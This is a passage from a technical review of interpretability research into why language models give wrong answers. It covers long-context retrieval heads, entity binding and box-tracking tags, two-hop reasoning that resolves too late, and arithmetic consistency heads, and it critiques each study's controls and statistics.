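They also try to measure the gap between what the state contains and what the output reflects. Their unit is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. With M equally likely values and an error rate of ε, a standard result called Fano's inequality gives:

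information in the output ≥ ln M − h(ε) − ε ln(M − 1), where h(ε) = −ε ln ε − (1 − ε) ln(1 − ε)

With 50 values, the maximum is ln 50, or 3.91. In the two-key task at k = 256, the right value ranked first among the candidates in 25.5% of trials, which gives 0.45. The probe's 73.9% accuracy gives 2.32.

These numbers don't prove a large gap, because 0.45 is only a lower limit on the information in the output. A model that always named the next value on the list would never be right, yet its answers would carry complete information about the right value. To prove a gap, the team would need an upper limit for the output. They acknowledge that the 2.32 is a rough equivalent and not a strict bound, because it covers only trials on which the model failed.

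*Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures* (2024) had already found that probes could identify where in a long text the crucial information was, even when the model didn't use it in its answer. It called this pattern "know but don't tell".

### Restating the value near the question

Karim and colleagues found a repair that requires no access to the model's internals. They restated the correct value every 128 tokens in the last stretch of filler. In the two-key task at k = 1024, this raised Qwen2.5-3B's correct answers from 0 to 399 out of 400. In the first-value task at the same k, the model's accuracy rose from 0% to 76%.

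The repair helped other models too. At k = 2048, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct rose from 0% to 85% in the two-key task, but only from 0% to 0.3% in the first-value task. Karim and colleagues attribute this exception to the model no longer giving any candidate. That can't be the full explanation, because even with the restatements the average value margin was −1.35, so a wrong candidate still scored higher than the right one on average.

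The repair shows that these models can copy the value when it is close to the question, so the failures depend on where the value is in the prompt. It doesn't identify the component responsible, because a nearby copy would help whether a head's matching gets worse with distance or the heads work well but a later MLP layer favours recent values.

Besides changing the distance, restating the value adds as many as eight copies of the right value at k = 1024. These copies come after the line for KEY2, so "apple" becomes the most recently assigned value. A model that ignored the keys and always wrote the latest value would fail every trial without the restatements and pass every trial with them.

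The team defined two controls for the repair. In the sham control, the inserted lines have the same format but irrelevant content, which would test whether the format alone helps. In the wrong-value control, the lines state the rival value, which should push the model towards that value. The paper describes both controls in an appendix but reports no results for them. Neither control would separate the effect of distance from that of recency. To do that, the team could restate both keys each time, with KEY2 last.

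Results from a more natural task, in which larger models chose an answer from randomly ordered options, suggest that distance isn't the whole reason the repair works. With no filler, Gemma-2-9b-it scored 33%, largely because it abstained on 49% of trials, and restating the value raised its score to 100%. Without restatements, its accuracy mostly rose as the filler got longer, reaching 82% at k = 2048. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct behaved more as expected, but restating the value at k = 2048 raised its accuracy only from 43% to 60%.

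Competition from similar items within the softmax seems a more likely reason for distance to matter than the theoretical one Karim and colleagues offer. They argue that if information about the value passes through a long chain of noisy steps, and each step loses a fixed share, what remains shrinks geometrically. But the last position in a transformer can attend directly to "apple" however far back it is, so the information doesn't need to pass through each filler token.

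### Late attention layers and late MLP layers

The team used activation patching to look for the failure inside the network. They built pairs of prompts at k = 256 with the same keys and values in the same places. One prompt of each pair had random filler and served as the good run. The other had filler with twelve copies of the rival, and there the model wrote a wrong candidate. The researchers then copied the output of one attention layer or one MLP layer at a time from the good run into the failed run, for each of the last eight layers. They measured the effect on the margin between the right value and the rival:

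restoration = (margin after patching − margin in the failed run) / (margin in the good run − margin in the failed run)

A value of 1 means the patch fully restored the margin, 0 means it had no effect, and a negative value means it made the margin worse. The team averaged these values over about 160 pairs per model.

The patches that helped most were from attention layers: 0.36 and 0.31 for two layers in Gemma-2-2b-it, 0.23 for one in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and 0.18 for one in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Some late MLP layers had negative values, including the last MLP layer in Qwen (−0.20) and in Gemma (−0.19). Karim and colleagues say that late attention layers restore the right value and late MLP layers corrupt it, and they conclude that the failures are in the late MLP layers. This conclusion is hard to reconcile with the paper's title, which attributes the failures to attention.

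However, the negative values don't support that conclusion. They mean that the margin fell when the team replaced the failed run's MLP output with the good run's, so these MLP layers were more favourable to the right value in the failed run. For Qwen's last MLP layer, the difference was 3.3 logits, and no later layer could have reversed its effect. If that layer had caused the error, copying in its output from the good run should have helped. Perhaps the last MLP layer reduces the lead of whichever candidate is ahead, which would be "apple" in the good run and "banana" in the failed one.

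The pattern in the MLP layers isn't consistent either. Llama's last MLP layer had a positive value, 0.07. In one of Gemma's MLP layers, restoration averaged −0.16, but the average margin rose slightly. The signs differ because averaging ratios gives great weight to pairs in which the two runs differed little.

The attention results fit the title better. Since attention outputs from the good run improve the failed run, the late attention layers must output something different when the model succeeds. But the difference may come from faulty input from earlier layers, so this doesn't show that the error began in the late ones. No single layer restored more than 36% of the margin on average, so the typical error didn't come from one late layer alone.

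Karim and colleagues removed individual attention heads from Gemma-2-2b-it in the first-value task. Removing one head in the last layer raised the margin for the right value by 0.51 logits, while removing one three layers earlier lowered it by 0.32. So some heads shift the model towards the rival value and others shift it away, much as Li and colleagues found in the coin puzzle. Karim and colleagues report only the change in margin, not how many wrong answers became right.

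### Creating errors by removing heads

A larger body of work instead starts with answers that a model gets right and removes attention heads until the answers become wrong.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "retrieval head" in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*. They hid a sentence, the needle, in a long unrelated text and asked about it. They counted a head as copying a token if, when the model wrote that token, the head attended most to the same token in the needle. Only about 3% to 6% of heads copied at least a tenth of the needle. Removing the 50 heads that copied the most brought every model's score on the test below 50%, while removing random heads lowered scores much less. In one case, the needle was a recommendation to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park. With the retrieval heads removed, the model's answer was the Golden Gate Bridge instead.

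That method finds only heads that copy words literally. In *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026) looked for heads that also work when the answer depends on what the needle means. They used NoLiMa, a test in which the question may share no words with the needle. For example, the text might connect someone called Yuki with the Eiffel Tower, and the model has to answer "Yuki" to a question that doesn't mention the tower.

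They score a head by what it writes as well as by where it attends:

contribution of a position = attention weight on it × how much the value copied from it raises the logit of the right token

The head's score is the total contribution from the needle minus the average contribution from an equally long stretch elsewhere in the text. In the paper's example, a head that puts 30% of its attention on "Eiffel Tower" contributes nothing to "Yuki" because its output is unrelated. Another head that puts only 8% of its attention there adds 1.3 to the logit for "Yuki".

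The researchers disabled a head by replacing its query with its average query. The head could still copy values, but the question no longer determined which positions it copied from. Qwen3-8B's NoLiMa score, which measures the overlap between the model's answer and the right one on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.401 to 0.321 with the top five heads disabled and to 0.000 with the top 50. Disabling 50 heads chosen by Wu and colleagues' method lowered it to 0.292, and disabling random heads never took it below 0.358.

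The method selects heads that raise the right answer's score, so disabling them could be expected to lower it. To address this, Gema and colleagues also disabled heads that write the right answer strongly but mostly from positions outside the needle. The score stayed close to its starting value.

The damage was also fairly specific to retrieval. With the same heads disabled, the models could still add and subtract two numbers, match cities to countries and answer questions about well-known facts. But Gema and colleagues found that accuracy fell sharply on long-text tasks. In Qwen3-8B, it fell from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs, and from 0.62 to 0.20 on BABILong, which requires tracking objects as people move them. Results varied more in other models. In Gemma-3 and OLMo-3.1, disabling the heads found by Wu and colleagues' method lowered MuSiQue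 accuracy more than disabling these heads did.

*Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) extends this to counting items in a long text. It reports that removing 32 retrieval heads from a Qwen model made 67.5% of its previously correct answers wrong, compared with 8.8% when random heads in the same layers were removed. For a Gemma model with six heads removed, the figures were 33.3% and 12.5%.

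### Necessary heads and natural errors

These experiments show that certain heads are necessary for right answers. They don't show that those heads have failed whenever an intact model answers wrongly, because the error may have another cause.

If a model writes "banana" instead of "apple", its retrieval heads may have attended to the wrong line, or an earlier layer may have supplied a bad query. The heads may also have fetched "apple" correctly while other components pushed the output more strongly towards "banana", as the probe results suggest for some errors in the two-key task. Removing the retrieval heads would produce errors whichever of these weaknesses the model has, so the experiment can't distinguish between them.

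Gema and colleagues scored heads only at moments when the model was writing a correct answer, so the scores describe successful retrieval and their choice of heads doesn't help trace wrong answers. Their experiment also disables up to 50 heads at once for the whole prompt, whereas a natural error may come from a small shift in one or two of them.

It is also unclear which of the 50 heads matter individually. Gema and colleagues compared their ranking with a second one, made by patching one head at a time from a normal run into a run without a usable needle. The two rankings shared only two of their top ten heads in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B. They recommend treating the selected heads as a jointly necessary group.

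Other selection methods find other necessary heads. In *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models*, Patel, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) searched for heads that attend to a word in one language while the model writes its translation. For English, only two of the top 15 in Qwen2.5-7B were also among the top 15 ordinary retrieval heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing 25 of the translating heads lowered scores by 37.3 points on reasoning tests that required no translation, while removing 25 ordinary retrieval heads lowered them by 19.5 points. So there are at least two largely different sets of heads whose removal causes many errors, and the size of the drop doesn't indicate which set, if either, caused an error the model made with all its heads intact.

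An experiment that starts from natural errors and tries to correct them is more informative. *Why Can't They Remember?* (2026) did this for Qwen2.5-Omni, a model that accepts audio, on questions about sounds from earlier in a conversation. On trials the model had failed, replacing the internal state at the last position with one from a successful trial that had the same answer raised accuracy from 0.13 to 0.75. Accuracy was only 0.17 with a state from a trial that had a different answer and 0.22 with one from a failed trial, so not just any replacement works. But the successful state probably contained the answer already, so the result shows only that the later layers can output an answer they receive. The original error could have come from a bad lookup or from anything else earlier in the network.

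Wu and colleagues studied natural errors only by observation. When an intact model extracted the wrong passage, its retrieval heads were active but focused on the wrong part of the text. When it made up an answer, the heads attended mostly to the first token, which carries little information. These patterns are consistent with failed lookups causing the errors, but they would also appear if an earlier component had given the heads a bad query. Wu and colleagues did not redirect the heads to the needle to see whether the answer changed.

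## Losing track of which object is in which box

Another way to study wrong answers is to work out how a model answers a kind of question correctly, then look for prompts on which that method has to fail. Researchers have done this for questions about which object is in which box. To answer them, the model relies on binding, its internal record of which items belong together.

### Two lookups to find one drink

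In the drink stories that Prakash and colleagues used, the model matched a pointer to an address and retrieved the payload stored there. They call this pattern a lookback. The pointer and the address match because both are copies of the same information, the source reference. The model places the address next to the payload at an earlier token, and the pointer at the later position where it will use the payload.

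Suppose Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the question is what Carla believes the cup contains. Llama-3-70B-Instruct answers in roughly these steps:

1. In layers 20 to 34, the vectors at "Carla" and "cup" carry marks for "second character" and "second object".
2. By layers 33 to 38, the vector at "coffee" holds copies of both marks as an address. Its payload is a mark of its own, "second drink".
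3. Other copies of Carla's and the cup's marks reach the final position by way of the question. They act as pointers, and the first lookup brings back "second drink", not yet the word.
4. The final position holds "second drink" from layer 34 to layer 52. Between layers 52 and 56, a second lookup uses it as a pointer and fetches "coffee".

The model processes the story before the question, so it can't look up the answer in advance. It can only store addresses that a later question might match.

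Prakash and colleagues tested whether there are two copies. They replaced the vectors at the characters and containers with vectors from a story that introduced them in the opposite order. The answer stayed the same, as expected if the pointer and the address had changed together. They then repeated the replacement while holding the vectors at the drinks fixed, so that only the pointer changed, and the model named the other drink. The attention head had correctly followed a pointer that no longer matched its address. A natural error could arise the same way, even if the lookup that retrieves the wrong drink is working correctly.

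### Where position stops working

Models can easily keep two characters apart by their order. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) used longer lists, of 20 groups, and found that models combine position with two other signals.

A small example shows how the researchers separated the three. In one text, Ann loves ale, Joe jam, Pete pie and Tim tea, and the question is about Tim. In a second text, Joe loves ale, Ann pie, Pete jam and Tim tea, and the question is about Ann. They copied the internal state at the last position of the second run into the first. If that state encodes "second in the list", the model should answer "jam". If it encodes "whatever goes with Ann", the model should answer "ale" (the lexical mechanism). If it points directly to the word "pie", the model should answer "pie" (the reflexive mechanism). Models need something like the third signal for questions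 such as "Who loves tea?", because "Tim" comes before "tea" and a position can't store information about words that come after it.

In Gemma-2-2b-it, position almost entirely determined the answer for groups at the start and end of the list, but accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle. Many of the other answers were items near the right position. Gur-Arieh and colleagues summarized this in a formula for the score of item i:

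score of i = a bell curve centred on the position + a bonus if i is the lexical item + a bonus if i is the reflexive item

The bell curve is narrow at the ends of the list and wide in the middle. On a scale where 1 means identical predictions, the formula scored 0.95 against the model's output. Position alone scored 0.44, slightly worse than treating all items as equally likely. The same general pattern appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

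*The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (Zhou, 2026) explains the blur geometrically. It treats the model's state after a question as the sum of a part specific to the text, an address for a fact's position (first, second and so on), and noise. If the model picks the nearest address, it makes a mistake when noise moves the state more than halfway to a neighbouring one. Zhou reports that the first address is the easiest to reach and that later ones crowd together. The addresses also carry over between texts. With four facts to choose from, adding the average difference between two addresses to the state made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct switch to the intended fact in 84.1% of cases. The rate was 53.9% for a Gemma model and 36.2% for a Llama model. Adding random vectors of the same length almost never worked.

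A model can still answer correctly when the positional signal is blurred, because in an ordinary run all three signals refer to the same item. They disagree in these experiments only because the researchers pasted in a state from another text. Errors become likely when the other signals weaken too. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues added 10,000 tokens of filler, the lexical signal declined, and positional information almost disappeared for the first half of the list, apart from the first item. They suggest this as a cause of models' known difficulty with facts in the middle of long texts. It might also contribute to errors when models report values from far back in a prompt.

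### Boxes whose contents change

These experiments all use facts that stay true. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when the facts change. Its prompts list the contents of seven boxes, then describe objects being added, removed or moved between boxes. For example, the apple starts in Box 0, the peach in Box 1 and the jar in Box 2. The prompt then says that a watch goes into Box 1, the jar comes out of Box 2 and the apple moves to Box 1. It ends with "Box 1 contains the", and the model should name the peach, the watch and the apple.

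To test whether CodeLlama-13B keeps track of all the boxes, as a person might, the team trained probes on its state at the final "the". One set predicted which box, if any, each object was in. Its accuracy on objects mentioned in the text stayed below 0.3, with chance at about 0.12. Another set predicted only whether an object was in the box in question, and its accuracy reached nearly 0.9, with chance at 0.5.

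The 0.9 is only slightly better than the roughly 86% a probe would get by always answering "no", since only about one mentioned object in seven is in the queried box. Precision and recall are more informative. When the probe placed an object in the box, it was right 57% of the time, and it found 63% of the objects that were there. At the box number in the question, two words earlier, those figures were only 9% and 36%. So the model seems to assemble the contents of the box at the last moment. A linear probe at one position could miss a representation of all the boxes, so the low score for all boxes doesn't prove that the model lacks one. But the team also looked for updated contents at the end of each operation and found little.

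In *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, Oh and Demberg (2026) reached a similar conclusion with a different test, where the text swaps the contents of two boxes. Replacing the model's state just after the swap sentence had a limited effect, while replacing it at the answer position had a strong effect whichever box the question was about. In Gemma-2-9B, 38 of the 672 heads were enough to answer correctly 89% of the time, against 34% for random sets of the same size. They did not test adding objects to boxes or removing them.

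Tang and colleagues traced how an object gets to the answer with path patching, a form of activation patching that changes only what one component passes to another. They found four groups of heads:

- Group D, in early layers, works at the box number where the text says what the box contains. It records the object's position in the list.
- Group C, in middle layers, works at the box number in the question. It attends to the earlier mention of that box and picks up the position.
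- Group B, also in middle layers, brings the position to the final token.
- Group A, in later layers, uses the position to attend to the object itself and raises its logit.

Groups B and A thus perform the last part of a lookback. Information about objects that the text adds later follows a similar path, though mostly through different heads in groups C and D.

This circuit explains how the model finds one correct object, but not how it lists every object in a box. On prompts that put something into a box, CodeLlama-13B's first object was correct 91% of the time, but its full answer was correct only 19% of the time. The model usually named either the original contents or the added objects, and rarely both.

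### A tag without a box number

Removal is harder to trace, because a correct answer leaves out the removed object. Tang and colleagues compared each object's logit with and without the sentence describing its removal. The sentence raised the removed object's logit much less than those of most other objects in the text, so the removed object fell in the ranking. This also happened, to a lesser degree, when the object was removed from a box that the question wasn't about.

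The team suspected that the model tags removed objects. They trained probes to tell whether an object was in a given box, had been removed from it or had never been there. In a sentence such as "Remove the jar from Box 2", the probes could detect this both at "jar" and at the box number. The team then erased the directions that the probes relied on, at one token and in one layer at a time. Erasing them at "jar" in early layers made the model name the jar again, but erasing them at the box number did not, so the model uses the tag on the object.

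The word order makes this a problem because "jar" comes before "Box 2" and attention only reads backwards, so the vector at "jar" can't contain the box number. It can record that a jar is being removed, but not from which box. The vector at the box number could hold the complete record, and the probes read it more accurately there, but the model apparently doesn't use that record to suppress the object.

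Tang and colleagues always mention the object before the box. A sentence such as "From Box 2, remove the jar" would let the tag include the box number. If the model still suppressed jars everywhere, word order would not be the reason.

### Prompts on which the tag must fail

In the original task, each object occurs in only one box. Removing the jar from Box 2 therefore leaves no jar in any box, so a tag that doesn't specify the box still gives the right result. A prompt can expose the fault only if it removes an object from one box while an object with the same name belongs in another.

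Suppose Box 0 contains a coin, and Box 3 contains a key and a coin. The coin is removed from Box 0, and the model has to say what is in Box 3. The right answer is a key and a coin. But the tag suppresses "coin" whichever box the question is about, so we would expect the model to name only the key.

Tang and colleagues tested this kind of prompt and two others. In one, a hat is removed from Box 0 although it is in Box 3, and the question is about Box 3. In the other, a peach is removed from one box and put into another, and the question is about the second box. They wrote 300 prompts of each kind and counted how often the model wrongly left out the object. For those failures, they erased the tag in one layer and counted how often the model then included the object. The table gives their result for the best layer, and its last column is the failure rate multiplied by the share of failures not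 repaired.

| Prompt | Model | Object wrongly missing | Failures repaired | Still missing after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same object in two boxes | CodeLlama-13B | 56% | 73% | 15% |
| Same object in two boxes | Llama-3.1-70B | 27% | 74% | 7% |
| Removal from the wrong box | CodeLlama-13B | 84% | 66% | 29% |
| Removal from the wrong box | Llama-3.1-70B | 49% | 59% | 20% |
| Object removed, then put back | CodeLlama-13B | 62% | 24% | 47% |
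| Object removed, then put back | Llama-3.1-70B | 1% | 50% | 0.5% |

The prompts with the same object in two boxes are the fairest test. When a prompt instead removes a hat from a box that never held it, a reader might reasonably assume that the writer got the box number wrong and meant the hat in Box 3. This could explain some of the high failure rates on those prompts.

Contrary to the prediction, Llama-3.1-70B almost always correctly handled an object that the text put back. Its 1% failure rate amounts to at most four prompts, so its 50% repair rate means little. The tag evidently lowers an object's score without ruling it out, and in the larger model a later "put" sentence can outweigh it. CodeLlama-13B often failed on these prompts, and erasing the tag fixed only a quarter of the failures. Tang and colleagues suggest that the model also has to track the order of the two operations correctly,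 which erasing a tag can't fix.

High scores on ordinary tests don't rule out this fault. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) reports that, on naturalistic stories, models with only 410 million parameters match human accuracy and large ones exceed it. A model that suppresses removed objects everywhere could still do well on such a test, unless the test includes cases where an object leaves one place and a similar one remains elsewhere.

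### Why a prediction is better evidence than a repair

In the coin puzzle, Li and colleagues started from wrong answers and searched for attention heads whose removal corrected them. Such a search can find heads that did not cause the error, even though removing them corrects it.

Tang and colleagues worked in the opposite direction. They first tested the tag's effect on prompts that CodeLlama-13B answered correctly and in which each object occurred only once. Their account then implied that the model would make errors on a kind of prompt that the original task didn't include, and which object it would leave out. An explanation such as "the model is bad at tracking changes" would fit these errors afterwards, but it would fit equally well if the model had named too many objects. The prediction could have failed, and it did for the larger model on objects that the text put back.

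The predicted errors are evidence that models ignore the box number in removal sentences, but they don't show where the network stores the tag. Anyone who guessed that models ignore the box number could have predicted the same errors without looking inside the network. The repair is evidence of where the tag is stored, because erasing a signal at one word restored most of the missing objects in two of the three kinds of prompt.

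Tang and colleagues don't report a failure rate for the same prompts without the removal sentence. CodeLlama-13B often leaves objects out of its answers anyway, so some of the 56% may be ordinary omissions. A further control, erasing a random direction at the same word, would show whether the repair depends on the tag or whether any disturbance there makes the model more likely to repeat the word.

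### What remains unexplained

Tang and colleagues conclude that something other than the tag probably causes the mistakes CodeLlama-13B makes on ordinary removal prompts. On these prompts, the model named a correct object first 84% of the time but gave the complete contents only 32% of the time. It often included the removed object or added objects from nearby boxes. If a weak tag were responsible, it should have suppressed the removed object less when the model answered wrongly. The researchers found no such difference in the logits, and a slight difference in the opposite direction in the rankings.

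They also did not find the heads that read the tag. The tag might refer to an object by its position in the list, as the circuit for finding objects does. To test this, they replaced the model's states across the whole removal sentence with states from another text. The answer changed as predicted in only about 15% of cases.

Until those heads are found, it isn't clear whether to call the error a failed lookup. When CodeLlama-13B leaves the pill out of Box 3, a head may have matched the right word and copied exactly what was stored there. The fault would then be in the stored tag, which doesn't identify the box the pill left. But the vector at the box number seems to hold a more complete record, so one could also say that the model reads from the wrong place. Finding the heads that read the tag and redirecting them to the box number would help decide between these descriptions. If the model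 then listed the pill in Box 3, it would have had the information all along and failed to look it up.

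## Two-hop questions and arithmetic checks: information that arrives too late

In some errors, every part of the network seems to work correctly, but one part produces its result in a layer that comes too late for another part to use it.

Information in a transformer only moves up through the layers. A head in layer 12 reads earlier positions as they stood after layer 11. If layer 22 computes something useful at one of those positions, only heads above layer 22 can read it, so the layer 12 head can't use it. Lower layers get the result only if the model outputs it as a token, which then passes through the network from the first layer.

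### Where each hop happens

To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model needs two facts: John Lennon performed "Imagine", and he was married to Yoko Ono. Researchers call this a two-hop question and call John Lennon the bridge entity. The prompt contains neither fact, so the model has to recall both from its weights, largely those of its MLP layers.

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, tested six open models with roughly 7 to 70 billion parameters on such questions. They studied wrong answers only where the model had answered each hop correctly on its own. They also dropped questions that the model could answer with "Imagine" or "performer" left out, since it could reach those answers without identifying John Lennon. Such shortcuts are hard to exclude completely. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting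 Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) use the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model may answer correctly because it saw her name and "United States" together in training, without working out the year.

Biran and colleagues used a method called Patchscopes to find where the bridge entity appears. They took the model's internal state at "Imagine" after a given layer and pasted it into another prompt, one that gets the model to name and describe whatever the state encodes. If the model wrote about John Lennon, they counted the bridge as present at that layer. They found it in 41% to 78% of cases, mostly in early layers. Yoko Ono typically appeared later, at the last word of the question.

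They also looked for the layer where information first moved from "Imagine" to the last word, partly by blocking attention between the two. The table gives the average layer for each event. The models have 32 to 40 layers, except Llama 3 70B, which has 80.

| Model | Bridge appears, right answers | Bridge appears, wrong answers | Information moves, right answers | Information moves, wrong answers |
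|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 8.9 | 9.1 | 12.8 | 8.1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 7.7 | 7.4 | 15.5 | 17.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.9 | 11.9 | 10.2 | 7.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 27.1 | 29.2 | 29.1 | 20.1 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 5.4 | 4.9 | 11.9 | 8.1 |
| Pythia 12B | 5.0 | 6.3 | 11.2 | 9.3 |

When the models answered correctly, the bridge appeared on average before the information moved. When they answered wrongly, the order was reversed in three of the Llama models, suggesting that the information reached the last word too early to include John Lennon. The other three models kept the normal order even in their errors, and in two of them the bridge appeared slightly earlier than in correct answers.

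The figures for movement are also not quite comparable between right and wrong answers. Blocking attention counted as having an effect on a right answer only if it made the answer wrong, whereas any change in the text counted for a wrong answer. This looser rule could make the movement look earlier for wrong answers.

However, in 33% to 65% of the cases the model got wrong, Patchscopes found the right answer (Yoko Ono in the example) at the last word. Either the model completed the second hop and then lost the result, or the pasted state contained only the information needed for the second hop, and the extra layers in the second prompt completed it.

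### Feeding a late state to an early layer

Biran and colleagues suspected that the second hop often fails because it starts in layers that no longer hold the necessary facts. The early layers hold facts, since they resolve the first hop. So they saved the state at one position after a late layer, ran the same prompt again, and replaced the state at an earlier layer with the saved one. They call this back-patching. If a state is moved from layer 20 to layer 5, for example, the layers in between process it a second time.

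At least one back-patch produced the right answer in 32% to 66% of the wrong cases, depending on the model and on whether the patch was at "Imagine" or at the last word. For Llama 3 70B, the share was about 57% at either position.

However, a case counted as repaired if any pair of layers worked. A model with 32 layers has 496 such pairs, and one with 80 layers has 3,160. If each patch had a 0.1% chance of producing the right answer, independently of the others, 496 attempts would repair 39% of the errors. Neighbouring pairs do nearly the same thing, so the real effect is probably smaller, but the published figure isn't enough to estimate it. That would require a control with the same number of attempts, such as patches with states from unrelated questions.

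The team also reports that back-patching kept 100% of the right answers. Here too, an answer counted as kept if at least one pair of layers preserved it, even if other pairs made it wrong. Biran and colleagues present the method as a form of analysis, not a practical repair. They expect chain of thought to work far better, which fits their account, since every layer can use the name "John Lennon" once the model has written it.

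### Pictures as the first hop

In *Too Late to Recall*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) tested back-patching with the layers fixed in advance. They studied models that accept images, where recognizing the picture is the first hop and recalling a fact about it is the second. For example, a model might be given a photograph of the Perito Moreno Glacier and have to name the country. The researchers discarded pictures that the model couldn't identify, and compared its answers with those of the text-only model it was built from, which was given the name instead of the picture.

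Of 14 models, 11 did worse with the picture. LLaVA-MORE-8B answered 23% of the questions correctly, compared with 41% for its text model, while Gemma-3-12B scored 40% either way. In three LLaVA models, linear probes could reliably identify the pictured object only from the middle or late layers on, whereas they could do so from the start in Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which lost little or no accuracy.

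For each LLaVA model, the team then took 100 questions that the model had answered wrongly but its text model had answered correctly. They copied the outputs of the text model's early MLP layers, computed from the written name, into the LLaVA model. This corrected 35% of the errors on average. Copying the same outputs to a random position corrected 16%, and back-patching between fixed ranges of layers corrected 13%.

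The 13% comes from different models and a different task, so it can't correct Biran and colleagues' figure, but it suggests that much of back-patching's apparent success may depend on picking the layers separately for each question. The gap between 35% and 16% also needs some caution, because the team chose the position for the copied outputs by estimating where they would most favour the text model's answer, which was right in all of these cases. The random patches did not have this advantage.

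Back-patching might also help simply because it runs the state through more layers. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) tested this by applying the same patches to written versions of the visual tasks, which are already in a form the early layers can use. In most settings, the gain was larger on pictures for the majority of layer pairs, so extra computation doesn't explain all of the improvement on pictures.

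Chain of thought closed the gap for some larger models, as the timing account predicts. Pixtral-Large, with 124 billion parameters, rose from 56% to 71%, close to the 72% its text model scored. But LLaVA-1.5-7B fell from 19% to 18%. *GraphSeer* (2026) tested Qwen3.5-27B on two sets of questions and reported that it answered 6% and 11% correctly when the subject was shown in a photograph, and 8% and 14% when the question named the subject. The model could name the subject in fewer than half of the photographs, so this gap may come from the model failing to recognize the subject rather than recognizing it too late.

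### Too late, or in the wrong form

The clearest support for the timing account comes from work on editing facts. Rank-one model editing writes a new fact into the weights of a chosen MLP layer. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) found that a fact written into an early layer worked best as the first hop, while a fact written into a late layer worked best as the second. Writing the fact into several layers raised two-hop accuracy by 15.5 percentage points, nearly doubling it. These results fit the idea that the two hops happen in order and that each can use only facts stored in the layers where it happens. They don't show how often a missing late copy causes errors with facts learned in ordinary training.

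*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) speculates about a rival explanation, that the bridge entity arrives in time but in the wrong form. In training, a model learns to produce "John Lennon" as an answer and, separately, to read "John Lennon" as the subject of a question. The internal state that makes it write the name may not work as the input for recalling a second fact.

Two later studies of models during training support this idea. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) found that small transformers failed at new two-hop combinations, and addressed this by adding training examples that map an entity to itself. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) replaced the bridge entity's state at layer 5 with a state for the same entity from a different question. As training went on, the replacement worked more often and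 two-hop accuracy improved with it. The study concludes that two-hop answers depend on the model learning to represent an entity similarly in different contexts.

If form were the only problem, moving a late state to an early layer should seldom help, because the state would still be in the form meant for output. Back-patching could therefore help distinguish the two explanations, but only if the success rates account for the number of attempts.

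Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, question whether models resolve the hops in order. They used Patchscopes on GPT-J-6B and Llama3-8B with questions of up to four hops. For two-hop questions that Llama3-8B answered correctly, the bridge entity appeared before the answer, as expected, at layer 4.6 on average versus 10.1. For four-hop questions, the final answer appeared at layer 4.2, before the first bridge entity at layer 5.6, which couldn't happen if the model worked strictly one hop at a time.

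Liu and colleagues propose instead that early layers recall many related facts at once and later attention layers pick out the answer. On this view, errors come from weak recall or weak selection, and back-patching helps by strengthening the early recall. An answer that appears so early could also be a guess from the question's wording, and they compare it to intuition. So their result limits the timing account for long chains, but doesn't contradict it for two hops.

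*Back Attention* (2025) locates many two-hop failures in a late stage, where the scores of competing answers conflict. Its remedy resembles back-patching in that it lets lower layers access the states of higher ones. This improved accuracy in four models on five datasets, which fits the explanation that information arrives too late, even though the paper's diagnosis is different.

### Checking a sum without working it out

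Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues found a similar timing problem in arithmetic (*The Validation Gap*, 2025). They gave four small models a word problem with a worked solution, such as "5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 13 apples", and asked whether the reasoning was valid. In some versions they changed one of the two 13s to 16, and in others they changed both, so the solution was wrong but internally consistent.

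The table shows how often each model both rejected the wrong solution and accepted the right one. A model that always answered "invalid" would therefore score zero.

| Model | Only the sum is wrong | Sum and final answer wrong in the same way |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 99% | 3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 88% | 12% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 90% | 41% |

When the text stopped at "5 + 8 =", all four models gave the right sum every time. So the models can add these numbers, but they seem to check a solution by comparing the two written numbers.

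The team traced the checking to what they call consistency heads. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, one such head is in layer 12 of 28. When the sum and the final answer agree, it attends strongly between their matching digits. When one is 16 and the other is 13, it attends strongly only between the first digits. When both are 16, the head responds as it does to a correct solution, because the two numbers agree.

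To test whether these heads affect the verdict, the researchers gave each model a solution with 16 in both places and replaced the heads' attention patterns with those the heads had produced when only the sum was wrong. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, they patched six heads. All four models became much better at rejecting the wrong solution. The researchers also patched six random heads as a control, and they conclude from the comparison that the consistency heads govern the verdict.

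The control could be stricter. All six consistency heads are in layers 12 and 13, while the random ones are in layers 1, 4, 9, 10, 11 and 27, so the comparison doesn't show whether other heads in layers 12 and 13 would have the same effect. The team also multiplied the pasted attention by at least 3.1, so the test shows that the heads can change the verdict when amplified, but they may not do so at their normal strength.

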